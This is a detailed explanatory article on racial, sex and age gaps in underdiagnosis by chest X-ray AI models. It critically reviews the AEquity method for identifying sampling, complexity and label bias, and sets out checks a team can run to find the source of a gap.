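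Matching left a gap of five or six points for pleural effusion. The model also raised fewer false alarms in Black patients, so it was generally giving them lower scores for effusion. Effusion labels are less common in Black patients in both collections (33% compared with 41% of White patients' images in CheXpert, and 16% compared with 27% in MIMIC-CXR), and the model may have learned this difference. The lower label rates could reflect less disease, missed diagnoses or both. A difference in how effusion looks is less likely to be the main cause, because the AUROC after matching was slightly lower in Black patients in CheXpert (0.85 compared with 0.87) but slightly higher in MIMIC-CXR (0.90 compared with 0.89).

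### Are the "no finding" labels less accurate in some groups?

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, checked some of the labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each sex in each of three ethnic categories, and judged whether each one described any disease.

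The software's labels were right only 64.1% of the time. Accuracy differed significantly by age, but not by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

The age difference in label errors does not explain the 2021 finding. If software often labels ill older patients "no finding", a model trained on those labels should learn to miss disease in older patients, but in MIMIC-CXR the model missed disease most often in young patients.

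Labels that are equally accurate across ethnic groups can also still bias a model. The check measured the share of "no finding" labels that were right, but a model's bias depends more on the share of ill patients who received that label. Suppose 64.1% of "no finding" labels are right for both Black and White patients, and the software never labels a disease that is absent. In the data that Glocker and colleagues used, "no finding" covers 38% of Black patients' images and 29% of White patients'. The wrong labels then make up about 14% of all Black patients' images and 10% of White patients', or about 18% and 13% of the images that should have a disease label.

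These percentages are only illustrative, since the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points between the two groups' accuracy. But they show that the software could have mislabelled ill Black patients more often even though the check found no significant difference.

The radiologist also read only the reports, not the X-rays, so the study could not detect diseases that the original radiologist overlooked. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues were most concerned about this kind of label bias.

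Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the labels by comparing the model's scores with what happened to patients in hospital. If the model were underestimating disease in one group, patients in that group should do worse than others with the same score. Black and White patients with the same "no finding" score had similar death rates. Patients recorded as "Other" died more often and stayed in hospital longer than others with the same score, so the model may have underestimated how ill they were.

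This is useful because the outcomes don't depend on how anyone read the X-ray. But they are crude measures, because many people die in hospital of causes that a chest X-ray can't show, and a patient may stay longer for reasons unrelated to illness.

### How technicians take the X-ray

Differences in how hospitals take X-rays are another possible cause. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical settings affect how well a model can recognise race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. One correction, mentioned earlier, was to use a separate cut-off for each X-ray view.

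An invented example shows how the view could matter. Technicians usually X-ray patients standing up, but use a portable machine for those too ill to leave their beds. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients on standing X-rays and 10% on bedside ones, whatever their race. If half of the ill patients in group A are X-rayed standing up, the model misses 20% of them. If 70% of those in group B are, it misses 24%. A separate cut-off for each view could remove this gap without the hospital needing to know anyone's race.

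Younger and healthier patients are more likely to be able to stand, so this explanation and the one based on age and disease may account for some of the same gap. It would therefore be wrong to add their effects together.

### Do the models use race?

A model that can recognise race could learn a different rule for each racial group, but recognising race doesn't prove that the model uses it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models trained to detect disease contain a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race, and linked this to performance gaps. The researchers measured this information by keeping each trained network fixed and replacing its last layer with one that predicts the patient's group.

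Glocker and colleagues had shown that this method can't establish whether a model uses race. On CheXpert, they applied it to a network trained only on everyday photographs. The new layer distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.78, the same as with the disease model. Even with a network with random weights, it reached 0.67. Race is so easy to extract from an X-ray that a layer trained to find it will succeed with almost any network.

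Removing a gap at one hospital also does not guarantee that it will stay closed elsewhere. According to MIT, where the 2024 study's lead authors worked, gaps reappeared when the team applied its corrected models to patients from other hospitals. One would expect this if the gaps depend partly on the mix of patients.

Researchers were still working on these questions in 2026. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, examined the difference between a model containing information about patient characteristics and using it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) examined how processing the images before training affects how models encode race and how robust they are.

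### Newer models have similar gaps

Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited one in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, using 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients. Health Imaging's *AI shows bias based on race and sex* reported that the model's performance on "no finding" fell by 6.8% to 7.8% for female patients.

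This result suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the data. The other 2023 study by Glocker's team used a CheXpert sample of the same size, and its ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.87 for both sexes. If women's X-rays or labels fully explained the gap between the sexes, that network should have had one too.

Vision-language models are foundation models that learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one on MIMIC-CXR and found that its underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. That gap is several times the racial gaps that Glocker and colleagues measured. Groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer false alarms.

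A model that learns directly from reports doesn't need software to label them, so labelling software is unlikely to be the only source of such gaps. But the training reports would still omit any disease that radiologists overlooked, and the researchers used the "no finding" label to test the model.

### How much can each bias explain?

A shortage of patients explains little of the racial gap. Asian patients made up only 4% of the MIMIC-CXR images that Glocker and colleagues used, yet the model missed disease in them less often than in White patients. Female patients had a higher underdiagnosis rate in the 2021 study, although they made up 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images. Larrazabal and colleagues found worse results for women when they trained models mostly on men, but their training data were much more imbalanced than MIMIC-CXR.

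Glocker and colleagues also trained models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR separately and tested each model on patients from both Boston and Stanford. Black patients accounted for 7% of the training images in CheXpert and 18% in MIMIC-CXR. In Boston, models trained on either dataset missed 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients. At Stanford, both missed 23% and 20%, respectively. The gap depended on which patients were tested, not on the share of Black patients in the training data.

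*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the original team, is consistent with this conclusion. It found gaps in true positive rates for every disease and every dataset, but the gaps did not correlate significantly with a group's proportional disease burden. The combined dataset had the smallest gaps, so more varied data may still help.

Sampling bias in the broader sense could have a larger role. The Black patients in these collections may be younger and have different diseases because of who lives near the hospital, who can get an appointment or who goes to the emergency department instead. If access to care determines who gets an X-ray, the difference in age and disease results from non-random sampling. The collections include only people who had an X-ray, so they can't show whether this happened.

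Complexity bias poorly explains the gaps in underdiagnosis by race and age. The AUROC for "no finding" is nearly the same in Black and White patients. Zhang and colleagues found that it is much lower in older patients, but the 2021 study found the most underdiagnosis in the young. The gap between the sexes is less clear, since Weng and colleagues found that even its direction for one lung disease depended on the dataset.

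Label bias is the hardest to assess. Suppose disease is equally common in Black and White patients, and missed diagnoses are the only reason "no finding" covers more of the Black patients' images. In MIMIC-CXR, the records would then have to omit about 13% of the disease in Black patients, beyond whatever they omit in White patients. In CheXpert, where "no finding" covers 10% of Black patients' images and 8% of White patients', the figure would be about 2%. Two teaching hospitals could differ that much in missed diagnoses, but it seems at least as likely that they see different mixes of patients.

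Jones and colleagues point out that, for any dataset, there are opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well, so further analysis of the same labels is unlikely to show which bias is responsible. Radiologists could instead reread a sample of the original X-rays without knowing the patients' race or seeing the first report. The 1,200 cases that Zhang and colleagues checked would be a convenient place to start because they already include women and men in each ethnic category, but a fair test would also need images labelled with a disease.

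## Can the amount of data each group needs reveal which bias is present?

The amount of data each group needs can show that two groups differ, but it can't reliably show why. AEquity, the method that the Mount Sinai team introduced along with its three categories, estimates this amount for each group and for both combined. In a dataset where researchers already knew the answer, the method identified the least biased label, and acting on its results improved some predictions for Black patients. But its rules for identifying each bias overlap, and in two of the main published examples, the team collected data from the group that its own algorithm would not have chosen.

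### How AEquity works

For chest X-rays, the method has five steps:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. Gulamali and colleagues used 512 Black and 512 White patients from MIMIC-CXR, about 3% of the available data.
2. Pass each X-ray through an existing image-recognition network, which turns it into a list of numbers. This network stays fixed.
3. Train an autoencoder on those lists. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a much smaller summary (here, just two numbers) and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.
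4. Repeat the training with larger and larger samples, plot the loss against the sample size, and find where the curve bends most sharply.
5. Do this for each diagnosis in each group, and then for both groups combined.

The AEq value is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size at the bend, so an increase of one means that the group needs twice as many examples. To find the bend, the team fits a curve to the losses and calculates its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. An invented example shows the idea:

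| Sample size | Loss | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | – |
| 256 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 512 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | +0.07 |
| 2,048 | 0.37 | – |

The loss falls steeply between 256 and 512 examples and then levels off. The slope changes most at 512, which gives an AEq value of 9.

This follows the definition in an earlier paper by the same team. The 2023 preprint instead gives the minimum of the second derivative, which would result in 256 examples and a value of 8. The algorithm in the 2025 paper sets AEq equal to the second derivative, which isn't a sample size. These may be misprints, and the code is public, but the papers alone don't make clear how to calculate the value.

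### Why use a network that never sees the diagnosis?

The earlier paper, *Autoencoders for sample size estimation for fully connected neural network classifiers* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), was about planning data collection. The researchers wanted to estimate how many labelled examples a classifier needs to do better than chance, without paying for labels first. An autoencoder needs no labels, so they compared its loss with a classifier's AUROC on eight image datasets, at 13 sample sizes from 16 to 50,000.

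Beyond the bend, the loss tracked the AUROC well for images of written characters and simple objects, with an R² between 0.75 and 0.92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The relationship was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (R² of 0.50), and absent on STL-10, which has larger photographs but fewer labelled ones (R² of 0.002). In a separate test on chest X-rays, the method estimated a minimum sample of 1,024 images for recognising pneumonia, which the team considered accurate.

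The preprint gives a theoretical reason for expecting the two tasks to go together. A classifier has to keep only the information that is relevant to the label, while an autoencoder has to keep everything. If the label captures everything meaningful about the X-ray, then

$$I(X;Y) \approx I(X;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

This can't be literally true of a yes-or-no diagnosis, because such a label carries at most one bit of information, whereas telling 1,000 X-rays apart takes about ten. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct the patient's build, the position of the body and any visible tubes, so two groups could need different amounts of data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The case for AEquity therefore rests on the observed correlations. They show that the loss and the AUROC improve together as a sample grows, but they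 don't show that AEq values can explain a performance gap between groups of patients.

### The rules for naming a bias

Gulamali and colleagues interpret the values as follows:

- If the combined value is at or below that of the oversampled group, they infer sampling bias and recommend balanced sampling.
- If the combined value is above both groups' values, or closer to the higher one, they infer complexity bias and recommend collecting data from the disadvantaged group.
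- If the two groups' values differ for the same label, they infer label bias and recommend the label with the smallest difference.

Their two main examples come from chest X-rays. The table gives the AEq values, with the corresponding numbers of images in brackets.

| Diagnosis | Black patients | White patients | Combined | Inferred bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 10.10 (about 1,100) | 9.50 (720) | 9.44 (690) | Sampling |
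| Edema | 8.78 (440) | 9.12 (560) | 9.48 (710) | Complexity |

The reasoning behind the combined value is sensible. If a disease looks the same in both groups, X-rays from one group help the network reconstruct X-rays from the other. If the disease looks different, the network has to learn more to reconstruct the mixture than to reconstruct either group alone.

(The estimate of 1,100 images for pneumothorax is larger than the whole sample of 1,024 patients. Either the team extrapolated the curve, or it calculated the published values on more data.)

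Sampling bias can be inferred only by elimination. Because the sample contains equal numbers from each group, its AEq values don't show how many patients each group has in the full dataset. A low combined value suggests that the groups are alike, so a shortage of patients might explain any performance gap. But a dataset with plenty of patients from both groups and no gap could have the same value.

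The preprint's results for Asian patients illustrate the problem. The combined value for Asian and White patients was below both separate values for eight of ten labels, which the team took as a sign of sampling bias. But the values for Asian patients alone tended to be lower than those for White patients, which would mean that their X-rays were easier to learn. Sawant, one of the researchers, later said there was too little data on Asian patients to draw strong conclusions (Yeh, 2025, *New AI Tool Addresses Data Accuracy and Fairness*).

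Inferring complexity bias has a different weakness, because the combined value measures how much the groups differ from each other, not whether one is more varied. Suppose a network needs 100 X-rays to learn each pattern of a disease, and group A shows two patterns while group B shows two others. The network would need 200 X-rays for either group alone and 400 for both combined. The rule would indicate complexity bias even though neither group is more varied. *AEquity*, the team's application to MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures, defines complexity bias in consecutive sentences both as a difference between groups and as greater variety within one group.

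### Why one group's value may be higher

Greater variety within one group should raise that group's AEq value. The resulting difference between the groups counts as a sign of label bias under the third rule.

In the published examples, the bias identified depends heavily on the choice of rule. Gulamali and colleagues took a difference of 0.47 between Black and White patients in the healthcare cost data as evidence of label bias, but attributed a larger difference of 0.60 for pneumothorax to sampling bias. They did not examine label bias on chest X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison. Their conclusions about pneumothorax and edema therefore assume that the labels are about equally accurate in both groups.

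AEquity could easily miss the kind of label bias that most concerns radiologists. The labels only determine which X-rays its autoencoder is trained to reconstruct. If radiologists overlook a random quarter of pneumothorax cases in group B, the remaining cases will look just as they did before, so the autoencoder can detect little except that the diagnosis has become rarer. If they instead overlook the subtle cases, the recorded ones will be more alike. Group B's value should then fall, making the group with the worse labels appear easier to learn.

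In the 2022 paper, Gulamali and colleagues warn that their estimate "by design, does not account for label quality". When they deliberately mislabelled synthetic data, the R² between the sample size and the classifier's AUROC beyond the bend stayed at about 0.7 with up to 10% of the labels wrong, but fell to 0.39 when half were wrong.

AEq values also depend on how common the diagnosis is. Lung opacity, a frequent label, had a value of about 7.5 (180 images), compared with about 9.95 (990 images) for pneumothorax. In the preprint's analysis by sex, the correlation between a label's frequency and its AEq value was −0.80 in MIMIC-CXR and −0.41 in both CheXpert and the NIH collection.

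A higher value in one group may therefore mean only that fewer of its patients have the diagnosis. This can happen even when the sample has equal numbers of Black and White patients, since fewer of the Black patients may have the disease. Gulamali and colleagues found higher values in Black patients for six of nine diagnoses and concluded that models would need more X-rays from them. Repeating the comparison with the same number of ill patients in each group would show how many of those differences remain.

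### Results on chest X-rays

To test the advice, the team trained models on 30,000 X-rays chosen with AEquity and compared them with models trained on X-rays collected without regard to race. They repeated each experiment 50 times. The gap in AUROC between Black and White patients narrowed by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The table gives the results for six of the nine diagnoses. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation means that fluid or other material fills its air spaces.

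| Diagnosis | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | Reported cut in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Edema | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 29.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 96.5% |

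The result for atelectasis is impressive because Black patients gained a lot and White patients lost nothing. The largest and smallest reported reductions in the gap between the groups are less impressive. The 96.5% reduction was for cardiomegaly, where the original gap was only about 0.01, and the 29% reduction was for consolidation, where the model became worse for both groups. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model's performance on White patients fell.

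The confidence intervals for these cuts are also implausibly narrow. The interval for pneumothorax is 49.3% to 49.5%, yet the interval for Black patients' AUROC after the change is 0.68 to 0.72, and White patients' AUROC was 0.73. The remaining gap could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, so the cut could be anywhere from about 80% to none.

For edema, the team added X-rays from Black patients only. The algorithm printed in 2025 would not have done this. When the combined value is higher than either group's value, it prioritises the group with the higher value of the two, which for edema is White patients. (Strictly, it covers only the case where "group 1" has the higher value, but the numbering is presumably arbitrary.)

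The choice still raised AUROC for both groups, from 0.72 to 0.79 for Black patients and from 0.75 to 0.78 for White patients. The gain for White patients is hard to reconcile with complexity bias. If edema looked very different in the two groups, X-rays from Black patients should have been of little help in diagnosing White patients. The low AEq value for Black patients suggests that their X-rays may instead have been clearer examples of the same disease. Petersen and colleagues suggested something similar about women's brain scans. But a lower AEq value is supposed to mean that a model generalises better, and the model performed worse for Black patients before the change.

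Some results do fit the algorithm. Among White patients with pneumothorax, the value was 9.89 for those on Medicare, 8.71 for those with private insurance and 8.95 for both combined. The algorithm prioritises Medicare patients here, and collecting more of their X-rays raised their AUROC from 0.59 to 0.65. The rule stated in the text is less clear, because the combined value is closer to the lower one. A shortage of Medicare patients could explain the same improvement, so the result supports the algorithm's advice more than the diagnosis of complexity bias.

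The analysis by sex can be checked against an independent experiment. In MIMIC-CXR, the values pointed to sampling bias for all nine diagnoses. Gulamali and colleagues note that this agrees with Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that balancing the sexes was enough. However, Larrazabal and colleagues ran their main experiment on the NIH collection. For that collection, the preprint by Gulamali and colleagues reports raised combined values for four of seven diagnoses and recommends collecting more X-rays of women. In Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment, adding more X-rays of women made no significant difference once the sexes were balanced. Their results are averages over 14 diseases, so the recommendation could still be right for some of them.

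### Comparison with balanced sampling

Outperforming a model trained without regard to race is a weak test, because a developer could simply balance the groups. The 2025 paper makes this comparison with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. For four of the nine diagnoses, including edema, the team used AEquity to choose the original mix of patients, an option missing from the printed algorithm. For the other five, whose AUROCs are in the table, it prioritised one group.

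| Diagnosis | White, balanced | Black, balanced | White, AEquity | Black, AEquity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.784 |
| Consolidation | 0.790 | 0.736 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Atelectasis | 0.851 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.840 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.808 | 0.737 |

Both groups' results improved for pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis and pneumothorax, results fell for both groups, and the gap narrowed only because they fell further for White patients. All the changes are small. For Black patients with pneumothorax, the fall of 0.003 is much smaller than the width of the confidence interval (0.708 to 0.767).

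The advice also changed with the network. With the older network, the team collected edema X-rays from Black patients only and balanced the groups for pneumothorax. With the vision transformer, it kept the existing mix of groups for edema and prioritised one group for pneumothorax. These results are consistent, because Gulamali and colleagues define AEq for a particular model. But if edema has complexity bias with one network and not with another, the bias depends partly on the network, and a hospital would have to repeat the analysis whenever it changed its model.

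The published tables don't compare AEquity with the simpler policy of always collecting more data from the group with worse results. This comparison matters because that policy would have led to the same choice the team made for edema.

### Black patients on Medicaid

The team also tested AEquity on patients who were both Black and on Medicaid, and reported how much the gap between them and White patients narrowed on six measures. Some of these figures are inconsistent. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the gap between two groups must be the same size on both measures, but the reported reductions are 33.3% for one and 14.4% for the other. The gaps should also match for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, and the false discovery rate, the share that are wrong, but they fell by 0.075 and 0.035. The team may have scaled each gap in a way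 the paper doesn't explain.

A result in the preprint's supplement is easier to interpret. For the label "no finding", the false positive rate fell by 0.10 in these patients, so out of every 100 who were ill, the model classified about ten fewer as healthy. Their AUROC rose by about 0.03. If this held up elsewhere, it would substantially benefit a group with some of the highest underdiagnosis rates.

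### Choosing between labels for healthcare need

AEquity's best result comes from the patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, in which cost is a biased label for need. Gulamali and colleagues took a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, and calculated AEq values for three possible labels. They counted patients as high-risk if they were in the top half for the label in question. The preprint gives the values for these patients:

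| Label | Black patients | White patients | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 7.13 | 7.59 | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.57) |
| Avoidable cost | 7.09 | 7.50 | 0.41 (0.32 to 0.49) |
| Active chronic conditions | 7.22 | 7.28 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |

The values correspond to about 140 Black and 190 White patients for total cost, and about 150 Black and 155 White patients for chronic conditions. The rule therefore selects chronic conditions, the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be fairer. It requires only a small sample and no comparison of how ill the patients were.

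The test is encouraging, but it covers one dataset with three labels and a known answer. A difference in AEq values doesn't show which group is sicker or which one the label harms. The rule doesn't check whether a label measures anything useful. If the hospital had recorded only the two kinds of cost, the rule would have chosen avoidable cost, with a difference of 0.41. It could also reject a perfectly accurate label for a disease that is more varied in one group.

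Among the remaining, lower-risk patients, the difference was 0.81 for each kind of cost and 0.34 for chronic conditions. The 2025 paper interprets this to mean that low-risk Black patients are more varied than low-risk White patients. But in the preprint's supplement, White patients have the higher value for total cost (7.84 compared with 7.03) and chronic conditions (7.31 compared with 6.97). Black patients have the higher value only for avoidable cost.

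The preprint also reports that choosing a better label raised the AUROC for Black patients by 0.11. The two AUROCs aren't directly comparable, because one model predicts chronic conditions and the other predicts cost. Chronic conditions may simply be easier to predict.

### Predicting deaths in a national survey

Gulamali and colleagues studied a case without a known answer using data on 47,261 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects interviews, examinations and laboratory tests from people across the United States. They calculated AEq values from samples of 400. The task was to predict death from any cause, and the possible labels were death within different periods.

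The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, the smallest of any period. The team therefore chose five years. For that period, the paper prints these values:

| Participants | AEq value (95% interval) | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 (6.53 to 6.66) | 97 |
| White | 7.00 (6.93 to 7.07) | 128 |
| Combined | 7.00 (6.93 to 7.07) | 128 |

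The text cites a combined value significantly larger than both of the others as evidence of complexity bias, but the printed combined value is identical to the White value. The printed Black and White values also differ by 0.40, not 0.60. Some of these numbers may be misprints, but if they are right, the evidence for complexity bias is weak. A combined value equal to the higher of the two fits the looser version of the complexity rule, but it fits the sampling rule equally well if White participants are the oversampled group.

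The team then prioritised data from Black participants. As with edema, the group they chose had the lower value, so the algorithm as printed would have prioritised White participants instead.

The resulting model reduced the AUROC gap by up to 80%, or 0.08, and did better than balanced sampling and calibration. Calibration was a weak baseline, because it normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged and so can do little about a gap in AUROC. The main comparison also changed two things at once, replacing one-year mortality with five-year mortality and the original mix of participants with a new one. According to the paper, both changes helped. However, one-year and five-year mortality are different outcomes, and the first is not an inaccurate record of the second. A doctor who needs to know a patient's risk over the next year would gain nothing from switching to the longer period.

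### Limits and use so far

Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Collecting more data is expensive, though they suggest that easier regulatory approval could offset some of the cost. Targeting disadvantaged groups for data collection also raises ethical concerns, given the history of mistrust. So far the method is mainly for classification, and a team that finds label bias may have to pay experts for new labels.

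The researchers also accept that AEquity can't identify why a bias arose. If the values suggest complexity bias, one possible reason is that patients with poor access to care arrive with more advanced disease, but the values can't confirm this. The researchers suggest adding data on access to care, and say that future work should test whether this helps.

Sawant described two further shortcomings of AEquity to Yeh. In one case, it reduced the bias against underserved patients but did not remove it. In the other, the model did badly because the task was difficult, not because one group was more complex than the other.

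A good test of AEquity would be to plant a known bias in clean data and see whether the method identifies it correctly. Neither paper's main results include such a test, although other researchers have planted biases to study how models respond. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) planted missed diagnoses. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) planted wrong labels in a set of mammograms. When the errors affected images from one of the less common scanner manufacturers, the model's learned features shifted mainly for those images. When the images were split randomly into three groups and the errors affected one of them, the features shifted equally in all three. A method that looks for differences between groups could therefore miss label bias in a group that can't be identified from the images.

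AEquity is fairly easy to try. The code is free, and according to MIT Solve, an analysis takes about 7 minutes on an ordinary computer for a table with 150 columns, or 25 minutes on a graphics processor for a standard set of chest X-rays. In its application, the team planned to use AEquity first across Mount Sinai's own data and eventually to have the US government require it as a condition of Medicare and Medicaid reimbursement.

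Progress has been slower than that. In October 2025, the team was getting feedback from a few researchers at Mount Sinai, and Sawant told Yeh that the code needed to be easier to use. TechTarget reported that Nadkarni, the senior researcher, called such tools "only part of the solution". By December 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication or a clinical use of the method.

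## How can a team find out which bias it has?

A team needs facts from outside its dataset to find out which bias it has, because different causes can produce identical data. These facts could be a second opinion on the diagnoses, an account of how patients entered the dataset, or a measurement the model wasn't given. With them, the team can run a series of checks to rule out some explanations and see how much of a gap each repair would close.

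### Why the data can't settle the question

Jones and colleagues draw each explanation as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In the simplest diagram, a patient's disease $Z$ causes the visible signs $X_Z$ and the label $Y$, and the patient's group $G$ affects only the features $X_A$ that reveal the group:

$$Y \leftarrow Z \rightarrow X_Z \qquad\qquad G \rightarrow X_A$$

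Nothing connects the group to the disease here, so recognising the group doesn't help a model. Each kind of bias adds an arrow from the group $G$. An arrow to $Z$ means that the disease is more common in one group, an arrow to $X_Z$ means that it looks different in that group, and an arrow to $Y$ means that people label it differently in that group.

The examples of Alzheimer's disease and skin lesions show why the diagram can't be inferred from the data. The link between age and Alzheimer's is real, while the link between race and skin disease can come entirely from which patients reach the clinic.

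To illustrate the second example with invented numbers, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with a lesion, and 10% of the lesions in each group are cancerous. Everyone in group A reaches the clinic. In group B, all 100 people with cancer reach it, but only 300 of the 900 with harmless lesions do. The clinic's records then show cancer in 10% of group A and 25% of group B. The records would look the same if both groups had equal access and cancer really were more common in B.

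The right response differs, though. Removing information about age would make an Alzheimer's model worse, but in the skin example, resampling the patients or removing information about race could be sound.

### The three-step framework

Jones and colleagues suggest that a team reason about its dataset in three steps:

1. Identify the difference. Does the disease look different in one group, is it more common there, or do similar patients in different groups receive different labels?
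2. Decide whether the model should use the difference, considering whether it will last, whether it has a biological cause and whether using it is ethical.
3. Choose a remedy and a way to measure success. If the difference is legitimate, ordinary training is probably suitable, and the team can test the model on data like the training data. If it isn't, such a test can mislead. More data or resampling may correct a distorted prevalence, and consistent relabelling may correct biased labels. For an unfair difference in how the disease looks, there may be no remedy except better data.

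Real datasets can have several of these faults at once, and Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that could handle legitimate and unfair differences together.

The framework provides questions for the first step but no tests. Petersen and colleagues list tests for most of the possible causes but warn that none is guaranteed to work. The checks below roughly follow their recommended order, starting with whether the gap is real.

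### Check the labels first

To check for label bias, the team can draw a random sample of patients from every group, including some labelled ill and some labelled healthy. Experts then diagnose them again without seeing the group, the original label or the model's prediction. Evidence that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement, such as a biopsy, is better than a second diagnosis. If the original doctors missed a larger share of ill patients in one group, or wrongly diagnosed a larger share of healthy ones, the labels are biased.

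The team has to scale the results back up to the whole dataset. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients in a group are labelled ill. The experts confirm 90% of these labels but find that 5% of the patients labelled healthy are ill. That gives 90 ill patients among the 100 labelled ill and 45 among the 900 labelled healthy. The group therefore has about 135 ill patients, and a third of them are labelled healthy.

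Checking the labels comes first because every later test relies on them. Errors in one group's test labels can make its learning curve level off at too high an error rate, which looks like a lack of information in the inputs. Matching patients by diagnosis doesn't work if the diagnoses are wrong. Even a perfect new blood test would appear wrong whenever it disagreed with a mistaken label.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) shows how much the choice of labels can matter. The researchers trained models to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. The dataset has two outlines of every tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from software. They measured how well outlines agreed with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no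 overlap.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Patients up to 40 | Patients 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Software's | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Software's | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model. Testing it against the software's outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was. Training on those outlines made the real gap 66% larger.

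The third row is less certain than the second because it involves a separately trained model. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues replaced the best expert outlines in the older group with the software's outlines. If this had any effect, it should have worsened older patients' results, but their score rose and the gap widened to 0.057. Gaps can probably move by almost 0.02 between training runs by chance, although the researchers treat the gap as stable.

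The team should correct the labels in the validation set too. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* found that groups' results differed notably depending on whether the validation labels used to choose the cut-off were unbiased.

This check can fail if the second opinion has the same flaw as the first. Only patients whom a doctor referred have biopsies, and experts who reread a blurred image may miss the same tumour.

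### Compare the data with the patients the model will serve

Next, the team compares the people in the dataset with everyone the hospital expects to use the model on. It looks at age, severity of illness, insurance, referral route and the share of ill patients within each group, and counts how many people each exclusion rule removed. A large mismatch suggests sampling bias.

One shortcut is to train a second model to tell the two sets of patients apart, which is how Tan and colleagues measured the similarity between hospitals. If the second model does no better than chance, the patients are alike in the data it was given. They may still differ in ways nobody recorded, and a hospital's own register also leaves out people who never reach the hospital. A mismatch doesn't prove harm, since the first model may work just as well for the missing patients.

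The same count shows which gaps the team could detect at all. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use a standard approximation for the smallest difference in true positive rates that a test has an 80% chance of finding:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ill patients in the smaller group and $p$ is a typical rate, set at 0.30. With 30 ill patients, the smallest detectable gap is about 33 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 330 ill patients, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,320.

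In simulated data, error rates differed by about 11 percentage points between age groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 ill patients, so the lack of a significant difference was almost no evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

### Match the groups

The team then compares patients of similar age, severity and diagnosis. If the gap disappears, it probably came from the mix of patients. Most of the racial gap in underdiagnosis disappeared when Glocker's team matched chest X-ray patients in this way. If the gap stays, possible causes include a shortage of data, a difference in how the disease looks, and label bias.

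Matching can also help explain why a model appears to do better for a minority. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the study, yet the AUROC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. They matched each Black patient to one or two similar White patients. The AUROC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

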